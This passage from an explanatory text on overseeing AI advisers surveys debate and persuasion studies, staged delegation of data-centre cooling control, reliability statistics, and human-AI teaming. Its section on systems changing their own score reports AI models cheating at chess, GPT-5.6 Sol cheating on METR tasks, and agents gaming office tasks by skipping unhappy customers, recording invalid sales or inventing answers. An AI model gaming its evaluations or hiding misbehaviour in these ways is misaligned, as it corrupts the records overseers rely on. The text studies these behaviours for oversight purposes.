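Early tests with people gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes other experiments in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In its own experiment, where debaters quoted evidence from a text that the judge could not read in full and the judge could ask questions, debate did better than consultancy.

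*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between AI systems, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, which used a single adviser. When the adviser argued against what mainstream judges already believed, it talked many of them out of correct answers, and accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

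In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known developments in science and technology, and about half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in turns of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while it was near 50% after consultancy. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for a high-stakes decision.

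Two further results suggest how to get more accurate answers from such judges. Across the debate experiments, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. When the researchers combined individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence, the votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Judges who discussed the question in groups after watching a debate did not become more accurate.

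Automated judges gave less reliable results. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. A company would have to test whichever model it chose as judge.

### Convincing and correct

Each of these set-ups depends on the judge finding true arguments more convincing than false ones. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time. If it convinces the judge 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, a convinced judge should still put the chance that it is right at 80%, the same as before hearing the argument. If it instead convinces the judge 90% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, the chance rises to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%.

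A more able adviser can make a judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so their accuracy fell.

AI systems are already very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

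The AI seems to have won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A manager could also limit the length of each argument, although the experiment did not test whether this helps people judge more accurately.

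Policy proposals have no agreed right answer, so these results do not show that AI would persuade people of falsehoods equally well. A more worrying earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Some training methods made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and some prompts up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. A firm that keeps whichever adviser its managers find most convincing could therefore end up choosing a less accurate one.

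### Why two copies are not two witnesses

Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of one model as debaters because they are evenly matched. But copies also tend to share blind spots, as copies of KataGo did about rings, so a novice who watched two copies play on would probably not see the error. An amateur who knew the ring attack would be a better critic, though a much weaker player.

Two critics that each miss the flaw in 10% of flawed proposals will both miss it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 10% of the time if they always miss the same flaws. If they share a blind spot that covers 6% of flawed proposals and otherwise err independently, they will both miss the flaw about 6.2% of the time, nearly always because of the blind spot. A second run of the same model can still catch a random slip, but it gives much less protection than an independent critic would.

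Carro and colleagues found a related effect among language models acting as judges. Discussing a debate they had read raised the accuracy of mixed panels, each with seven judges drawn from five different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a change small enough to be chance. Among the copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, while the opposite was true in the mixed panels. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference.

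A judge may also favour debaters from its own model family. Kenton and colleagues suspected this when they noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than expected given its general ability.

### Using rival advisers in a firm

Buying the critic from a different supplier is a sensible start, but two suppliers may have trained their models on much the same data. A firm can use old cases with known results to measure how often both systems were wrong on the same case. Suppose two forecasting systems were each badly wrong on 20 of 200 such cases. If their errors were independent, the second would have been wrong on about two of the first one's 20. If it was wrong on 12 of them, it could have caught at most eight of the first system's errors.

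The firm can also assign one system to argue against every major proposal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that some experiments force systems to defend assigned positions. A system forced to oppose every proposal will object to sound plans too, so the board can't judge a plan by whether the system objects. Irving and colleagues let both debaters give the same answer, and a firm could similarly allow its opposing system to concede. It could then test that system on past proposals, some sound and some with known flaws, and count false alarms as well as flaws found. If the two systems differ in skill, the board can have them swap sides and argue the question again. If the same system wins both times, the board is probably responding to the debater more than to the case.

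The order of steps also matters. Miller and colleagues suggest that a player choose a move before seeing any advice, then keep it or switch to one the adviser proposed. A board considering an acquisition could first read the target's accounts and main contracts, and each director could privately write down a price. The advisers would then argue for their conclusions, citing a page for every factual claim. The directors would vote before discussing the case, so that a confident colleague could not sway them all. None of these experiments tested a board, but the written prices would at least show how far the advice had moved each director.

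The advisers may then agree about everything in the documents and still disagree about the price, because one expects the target's largest customer to renew its contract next year and the other does not. Neither can prove their forecast, and more argument would mostly show who is more persuasive. The board can ask the customer, or offer a lower price now with a further payment if the customer renews.

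## Data-centre cooling: delegation earned through a measured record

No one can prove today whether a customer will renew a contract next year. But if a decision recurs often enough, an overseer can let a system make it many times under supervision and count the results. DeepMind and Google did this with the cooling of Google's data centres. Google could measure within minutes whether the temperature had stayed within its limits and how much electricity the cooling had used.

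### From advice to control

Data centres use pumps, chillers (machines that cool water) and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. The best setting for each depends on the others, the weather and the computers' workload. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version of DeepMind's cooling program, which only recommended settings. DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some predicted how efficiently the site would use energy, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the program could avoid recommending settings that would break the site's limits.

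The companies tried the program at a live data centre, switching the recommendations on and off. They reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the overhead, meaning all the energy that does not go to the computers, by 15%. These figures imply that cooling made up 37.5% of the overhead. If the computers use 100 units of energy and the overhead is 12, cooling takes 4.5 units and the program saves 1.8. The 40% cut in cooling energy then lowers the site's total from 112 units to 110.2, or by 1.6%.

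Operators told DeepMind that they had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the load over more machines, but that carrying them out took too much effort. By August 2018 a new version controlled the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted the effect of many possible actions and sent the best permitted ones to the plant. The companies gave it eight safeguards:

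- The program estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks each action against the operators' list of constraints, and the plant's own control system then checks it against a second list.
- The companies monitor the system continuously for violations of the constraints.
- If a violation occurs, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state.
- Transfers of control are gradual, so that the equipment does not change abruptly.
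- The program, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant communication with the plant.
- The ordinary rule-based controller stays ready as a backup.
- Operators can override the program or leave AI control at any time.

DeepMind and Google also restricted the program to a narrower range of settings than the plant allowed, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Most of these protections work even if the neural networks are badly wrong, except the confidence estimate, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. The constraint checks catch only dangers that someone has written down.

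Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The companies measured this themselves, against the sites' performance before AI control. Their graph uses a twelve-month average, which helps even out seasonal differences, but the measured gain also includes any other improvements since then. If a plant used 100 units a day last summer and 80 this summer under a new controller, the saving looks like 20%. But if this summer was cooler and the old controller would have needed only 88 units, the real saving is about 9%.

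### Two buildings, on alternate days

A later trial addressed this problem directly. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to a university's cooling plant and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning means learning from the results of one's own actions. Their partner Trane, a building-controls supplier, provided the rule-based controller they had to beat.

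The two controllers alternated daily for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after every handover, when the previous controller's actions still affected the plant, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The program used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the comfort and safety limits about as often as Trane's controller. The comparison was demanding because Trane's controller had been tuned beforehand. The researchers all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so this was still not an outside audit.

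*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the trial as evidence but notes that it consists of two field experiments, much less than a broad and lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one used there.

The past records were poor training data. Trane's controller followed fixed rules, so many settings had hardly varied. Models trained on these records often predicted energy use accurately from the weather and demand alone, but they ignored the settings and so were useless for choosing them. The hotel program had a similar problem because its data included high prices only on busy nights.

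The engineers caught this by testing models against a few dozen relationships they knew should hold. When demand is low, for example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one, so a sound model should predict that switching one off saves energy. They combined these tests into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They would accept a larger average prediction error in return for a model that correctly captured the effects of the settings.

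The program had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. When constraints conflicted and left it with no permitted action, it handed control back to Trane's controller. It also handed back control if it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, and an operator then had to flip a switch before it could resume. During the trial, the engineers noticed that Trane's controller was taking actions that the program was forbidden to take, and they agreed with Trane to relax those constraints.

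### Handing over authority in steps

Staged delegation means handing over authority in steps, each dependent on measured results at the step before. The drinks distributor from the section on consistency checks could use it to delegate its stock orders:

| Step | What the distributor does | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past data | Gives the system last year's information and scores the orders it would have placed | What customers would have bought if the shelves had not been empty |
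| Run in parallel without effect | Records the system's order each week while the buyer orders as before | How suppliers and staff will react to the system's orders |
| Advise | Shows the order to the buyer, who accepts or changes it | How the system would do without the buyer's corrections |
| Act within limits | Lets the system place orders of up to 500 cases | How it handles larger orders |
| Widen the limits | Raises the cap to 1,000 cases after a set number of good orders | How it copes with conditions that have not yet occurred |

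At the advice step, the firm needs to record both the system's recommendation and the final order. If the buyer quietly corrects every bad recommendation, the warehouse will run smoothly and the system will look ready to work alone. The firm should also decide in advance which results would send the system back a step, because managers who have already cut the buyer's hours will be tempted to excuse a failure.

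Not every project needs all five steps in this order. Google's published account describes a move from past data to advice, then to control within limits, with wider limits planned. A parallel run takes little effort and is most useful where the outcome does not depend on who made the decision. It can test a forecast of next week's rain, because using the forecast doesn't change the weather, but it can't show how customers would have responded to a price they were never offered.

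### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose delegating an order saves $50 in staff time, and a failed order costs $20,000. Delegation breaks even when failures cost an average of $50 per order, which happens at a failure rate of 50/20,000, or 0.25% (one in 400 orders).

The firm has to show that the system fails less often than this. If each decision independently has the same chance p of failing, the probability of n decisions without a failure is

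(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To bring it down to 0.25%, the firm needs 3/0.0025, or about 1,200, decisions without a failure. A run of 400 decisions without a failure is weak evidence, because a system failing at the break-even rate would produce one 37% of the time.

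As with Freivalds' test, passing does not make a system 95% likely to be good. If a firm tries 20 systems that all fail at exactly the break-even rate, on average one will pass.

Good systems can fail the test too. One that fails in 0.1% of cases would earn the firm $30 an order after losses from failures, but it has only a 30% chance of getting through 1,200 orders without a failure. If the firm allows one failure, it needs about 1,900 orders to establish the same bound, and if it allows two, about 2,500. Before the test begins, the firm should choose how long it will run and how many failures to accept, because a manager who keeps extending a trial until the results are good enough will pass too many bad systems.

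Failures during the trial also cost money. A system with a 1% failure rate would save $60,000 over 1,200 orders but cause about $240,000 of damage. This is a good reason to collect much of the record while a person still approves each order. A bad system will usually fail early, and this one has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first 100 orders.

Limiting what the system may do reduces the evidence needed. If a cap on order size keeps the cost of a failure to $2,000 and the saving is still $50, the break-even failure rate rises to 2.5%, and about 120 clean orders are enough. Raising the cap so that a failure can again cost $20,000 requires ten times as many. A firm that starts by giving the system a narrow range can therefore benefit long before it could justify giving it full control.

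### Changed conditions and linked failures

Even if the record of the 1,200 decisions is accurate, it supports delegating only more decisions of the same kind. Suppose 60 of them were orders for new products, and all went well. Based on those 60 alone, the upper bound on the failure rate for new products is about 5%, twenty times the break-even rate. If new products then grow to 10% of all orders and fail 5% of the time, while the rest fail 0.1% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.59% and the firm loses an average of $68 an order.

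Conditions changed in the cooling trials as well. Sensor readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually made the chillers less efficient until they were cleaned. The trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons. The program saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, so the 9% and 13% savings may not hold for a whole year.

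The system can also change. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so the results describe a procedure for training and checking models, including its safeguards, rather than one fixed model. If a supplier replaces the distributor's system every month and the system places 300 orders a month, the upper bound for any single version can't fall below about 1%. The firm can combine the records of several versions only if it has reason to think that updates won't introduce new kinds of failure. Running each new version on stored cases before it goes live gives some evidence of this.

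Linked failures have a similar effect. Suppose the system places 20 orders every morning using one price file, and all 20 fail if the file is wrong. The 1,200 clean orders then amount to 60 clean mornings, and the upper bound on the rate of bad mornings is about 5%. A bad morning costs $400,000 and a good one saves $1,000, so the break-even rate is still 0.25%. The firm would need about 1,200 clean mornings, or almost five years of working days, to bring the upper bound down to that rate.

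Usually the link is only partial. If decisions come in batches of m and the correlation between results in a batch is ρ, a common approximation treats n decisions as worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 1,200 orders are worth about 414, which gives an upper bound of about 0.7%, and the firm needs around 3,500 clean orders to reach 0.25%. The cooling trials recorded data every five minutes, almost 300 times a day, but each controller had at most about 45 days at each site. Readings from one day share the same weather, so the number of days is a better guide to how much evidence there was.

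None of this arithmetic covers an opponent who looks for the system's failures, as KataGo's long record of ordinary wins showed.

### Decisions too rare to certify

After a decade, the company that buys two firms a year has only about ten purchases it can score. If none of the ten failed, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, which is too cautious for a sample this small.) Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 purchases without a failure, or about 30 years. By then the company would have replaced the system many times, and the firms on sale would be different.

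Pooling the records of many companies would give a larger sample, but their deals differ in size, industry and price, and companies may be slow to report their failures. Slow feedback is a problem even where decisions are frequent. Zillow, for example, kept buying houses faster than it could sell them and learn what they were worth.

The company can build a record much faster on the parts of the work it can check, such as sales forecasts. A system that forecasts the quarterly sales of 200 businesses will have 800 scored forecasts after a year, though they provide less evidence than 800 independent forecasts because the same economy affects all the businesses in a given quarter.

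### Separating luck from skill at poker

Each decision discussed so far either failed or did not. Many other results are amounts of money that depend heavily on chance, so good decisions can lose money for a long time. In 2015 the poker program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than nine big blinds (compulsory bets that set the stakes) per 100 hands, a margin that professionals consider huge. Yet after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, as Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) point out in *AIVAT*.

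Their method, called AIVAT, removes much of the luck from each hand. In its simplest form, it uses an estimate of what each possible deal is worth and calculates

corrected result = actual result − (value of the cards dealt − average value of all possible deals).

Suppose there are only good and bad cards, equally likely, and an estimate puts their value at +$40 and −$40. The average is zero. A player has these four hands:

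| Cards | Actual result | Luck in the deal | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −$30 | −$40 | +$10 |
| Bad | −$35 | −$40 | +$5 |
| Bad | −$45 | −$40 | −$5 |
| Good | +$50 | +$40 | +$10 |
| Total | −$60 | −$80 | +$20 |

The player lost $60 but did $20 better than expected with those cards. The corrected results vary much less from hand to hand. If the estimate of ±$40 is wrong, the correction removes less of the luck, but it still favours no one in the long run because good and bad deals are equally common and the adjustments average zero.

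AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of a player whose strategy is known, since good poker players deliberately vary their play. It also averages over the cards this player could have held. In one test on two-player poker, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from about 26 chips a hand to 8. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needed only about a tenth as many.

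The method proved useful with Pluribus, a six-player poker program that Brown and Sandholm presented in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* in 2019. Pluribus learned by playing against itself for eight days, which would have cost about $144 in rented computing. It does not adapt to its opponents. Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers worked, reports that Pluribus played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker.

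*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Pluribus lost money overall. Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives the result after the correction, a win of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Facebook AI, which helped to develop the program, translates this into about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so a player with no advantage would do at least this well about 3% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that Pluribus was the better player in this match, but it depends on the correction.

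Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse such corrections. After seeing the results of the Pluribus hands, they chose estimates of what each situation was worth. With one set of estimates, Pluribus and all 13 professionals appeared to win more than two big blinds a hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other estimates, they could "prove" with overwhelming statistical significance either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost. They stress that the original result was sound, and conclude that researchers should choose the estimates before they see the data.

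Firms can correct for luck too. The distributor could adjust its sales results for hot weather, much as the cooling researchers compared hours with similar temperatures. It should write down the size of the adjustment before the trial, or a manager who likes the system could blame the weather for every bad week. The correction in card games cannot favour either side because the exact probability of each deal is known, but a firm has to estimate how often hot weeks occur and how much they add to sales. If those estimates are wrong, the corrected record will be wrong too.

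### When the system can change its own score

A record is worthless if the system can alter the score. In a 2025 study, Palisade Research told language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some of the models cheated to win. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* (Klein) adds that two of them did so without prompting, for instance by changing the position on the board, and that others did so only after a prompt that stressed the engine's strength. Someone who saw only the wins might have concluded that these models were excellent at chess.

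Detecting the cheating does not always rescue the measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and the estimate depended mostly on how METR counted those attempts:

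| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts attempts where the model cheated as failures, but considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

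METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough to be caught. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that the model had only learned to hide its misbehaviour. A firm faces the same doubt when a system's reported failures suddenly stop. The firm can look for other evidence by checking a random sample of cases against the original documents.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary office tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gave models eight simulated tasks in which they could score well by doing something their users did not want. In one, a customer service agent was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, but could raise its score by sending the link less often to angry customers. In others, a sales agent could reach its quota by recording invalid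 sales, and a data-entry agent could invent an answer when the instructions for a task were missing. Every leading model tested did such things at least occasionally in most of the tasks. Explicitly telling the models not to, or giving them a way to give up on an impossible task, reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

Selective ratings can greatly inflate a record. If 80 customers would give five stars and 20 would give one, the true average is 4.2. If the agent leaves out half the unhappy customers, the average rises to about 4.6 even though the service hasn't improved. The firm can avoid this by sending the rating link itself. More generally, the system should not choose which cases count or be able to write to the record.

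Even an automatic measurement can mislead without any cheating. In the cooling trial, engineers used the main sensor on the shared water pipe to check that the water did not exceed 45°F, but the chillers' own sensors sometimes read 2°F higher. The program learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which gave a reading of 45°F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor is right. If the main sensor had been wrong, the water would have been too warm while the record showed it within the limit. A third thermometer, outside the program's control, could show which reading was correct.

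### Measuring business agents before deployment

Researchers are now trying to turn these ideas into a standard procedure for AI agents. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, propose in *READY or Not* (2026) that a firm first set a required level of reliability and list possible rules for human review, such as sending every answer below a certain confidence to a specialist. The firm uses one set of cases to find the cheapest rule that meets the target, then freezes that rule and tests the agent and the reviewers together on cases it has not used before. This avoids choosing a measure to suit results already seen, the mistake that Kim and Sandholm demonstrated.

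The procedure was tried on 16 systems that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. If a review costs $30, GPT-5.4 would cost about $2,900 more per 1,000 cases, despite the two systems' similar accuracy. Review costs less when a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, because people then review fewer answers that were already correct.

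The study's 750 cases are enough to test for 76% reliability but not for very rare failures. Even if a system handled all 750 without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.4%, above the 0.25% the distributor needs. Chatrath and colleagues also assume that the test cases are independent and typical of the agent's future work. A hospital that starts treating different patients or installs a new version of the agent would therefore have to test the agent again.

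## What people do with advice from a stronger system

Chatrath and colleagues tested a procedure on patients' records that sends doubtful answers to human reviewers. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. A specialist checking a mediocre system will probably do so, but a reviewer who is worse at the task than the system may not. Chess players have worked with stronger computer partners since the 1990s, and people often cite their experience as a reason to keep a human involved.

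### Advanced chess

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program during the game. He called the format advanced chess. As Kasparov recalled in The New York Review of Books in 2010, the players could rely on the programs to avoid tactical blunders and concentrate on planning. The programs also removed much of the difference between the players. A month earlier he had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but with computers they drew 3–3.

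In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with several computers each, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary PCs. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

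Cramton had a US rating of 1,685 and Stephen one of 1,381. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,685 would expect about one point from a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2,500. The pair describe their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or the programs' suggestions, and each investigated different ones. When either found a promising line, they compared the programs' evaluations of it. They knew how each program tended to judge certain types of position. In a decisive win over the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they used an opening Stephen had tried out in hundreds of online games, and later passed over a move that nearly every program ranked first.

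Kasparov's phrase "weak human" therefore understates their skill. They were weak at unaided chess but knew a lot about openings and chess programs. They also came close to losing an earlier match. About 50 teams entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and with so many entrants, luck can decide which good team finishes first. The result is good evidence that skill with computers can make up for a large gap in chess ability, but one tournament can't show how much the process contributed.

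### Do people still help a chess engine?

Machines soon did better on their own. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor computer playing alone came first in the qualifying stage of the sixth freestyle event, which had 112 participants. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that it finished only sixth in the final. The winner was the chess programmer Vasik Rajlich, playing with his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the openings.

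*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the same players' results in conventional, computer-assisted and engine-only chess tournaments. Skill at working with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess skill. A firm's best unaided forecaster may therefore not be the best person to supervise a forecasting system.

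Engines have become much stronger since those tournaments. The review *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) argues that people may still add value as engines improve, though at a different point in the work. It also notes that proving this requires results for the person alone, the engine alone and the team. Good evidence of this kind is scarce for current engines. In top-level correspondence chess, which allows computer help, players now draw nearly all their games, so a person has little chance to show an advantage.

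Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, looked for such an advantage in simulation by pairing Leela, the superhuman engine from the consistency tests, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. He found that the pair had high potential to outperform either partner, provided something could recognise when each had the advantage. A network trained to recognise this did so better than a chess expert. A person may therefore not be the best judge of when to play human-like moves, even if those moves can still improve on a superhuman engine's choices.

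### What 106 experiments found

Freestyle chess tournaments involved only one activity and attracted enthusiasts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Each result is given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

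| Human and AI together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better alone, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better alone, in tasks that required a choice between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
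| The better alone, in tasks that required creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. A company that compares its staff's results with and without the system will see an improvement and may never find out that the system alone would have done better.

In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, though the experiments did not test this directly.

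Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose a system is right in a share a of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share h of its errors but spoils a share f of its right answers. Review improves accuracy only if

(1 − a)h > af.

If the system is right 80% of the time and the reviewer corrects half its errors, the reviewer lowers overall accuracy only by spoiling more than 12.5% of the right answers. If the system is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5%. A reviewer who once improved the results can therefore make them worse as the system improves, even if the reviewer's behaviour stays the same.

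In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference on average. Results varied widely between experiments, and most experiments used the researchers' own tasks, so the averages are weak evidence of what would happen in any particular office.

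*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It found much the same pattern in almost entirely different papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison). This time, dividing the work into separate parts was associated with better results. That supports giving a system the subtasks it does best, though experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some extraction errors probably remain.

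### Aversion and appreciation

Reviewers lose accuracy both by ignoring good advice and by following bad advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants would do as students. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

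Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw a piece of advice and could revise their answer. The researchers measured the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses 160 pounds, is advised 180 and settles on 170 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Participants gave the same number more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

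The two findings are compatible if people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it too far once they see errors. Logg's participants generally had no feedback on how the algorithm performed, whereas Dietvorst's had seen it make mistakes. The alternative also matters, since the preference for algorithms in Logg's experiments weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals with forecasting experience gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. These explanations are tentative because they come largely from comparing experiments with different tasks.

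A buyer at the drinks distributor will remember the week when the system ordered far too much lemonade. The firm can put that week in context by showing the system's errors next to the buyer's for the same weeks. Dietvorst and colleagues also found, in a 2018 follow-up, that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting the buyer change each order by up to 5% might make the system acceptable while limiting the damage from bad changes. But the 5% limit would also prevent the buyer from correcting a gross error, so the firm would need a separate way to stop such orders.

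### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. It is a behavior, whereas calibrated trust is a belief. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. In most of them, people made a decision first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Suppose a credit clerk does this for 200 applications whose results the firm already knows. The figures are invented.

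| Clerk's first answer | System's advice | Cases | Clerk's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 0 |

The clerk was right in 135 of 200 cases (67.5%) when working alone and in 155 (77.5%) after seeing the system's advice. The system was right in 160 (80%), so the firm would have done slightly better by always following the system.

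The traditional measures look at all the advice of each kind. The clerk ended up with the right answer in 145 of the 160 cases where the advice was correct, or 91%, which sounds excellent. But in 110 of those cases the clerk had already chosen the right answer, so the advice changed nothing. Two newer measures count only disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clerk was wrong, the advice was right and the clerk switched. Here it is 35/50, or 70%.
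- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the clerk was right, the advice was wrong and the clerk did not switch. Here it is 10/25, or 40%.

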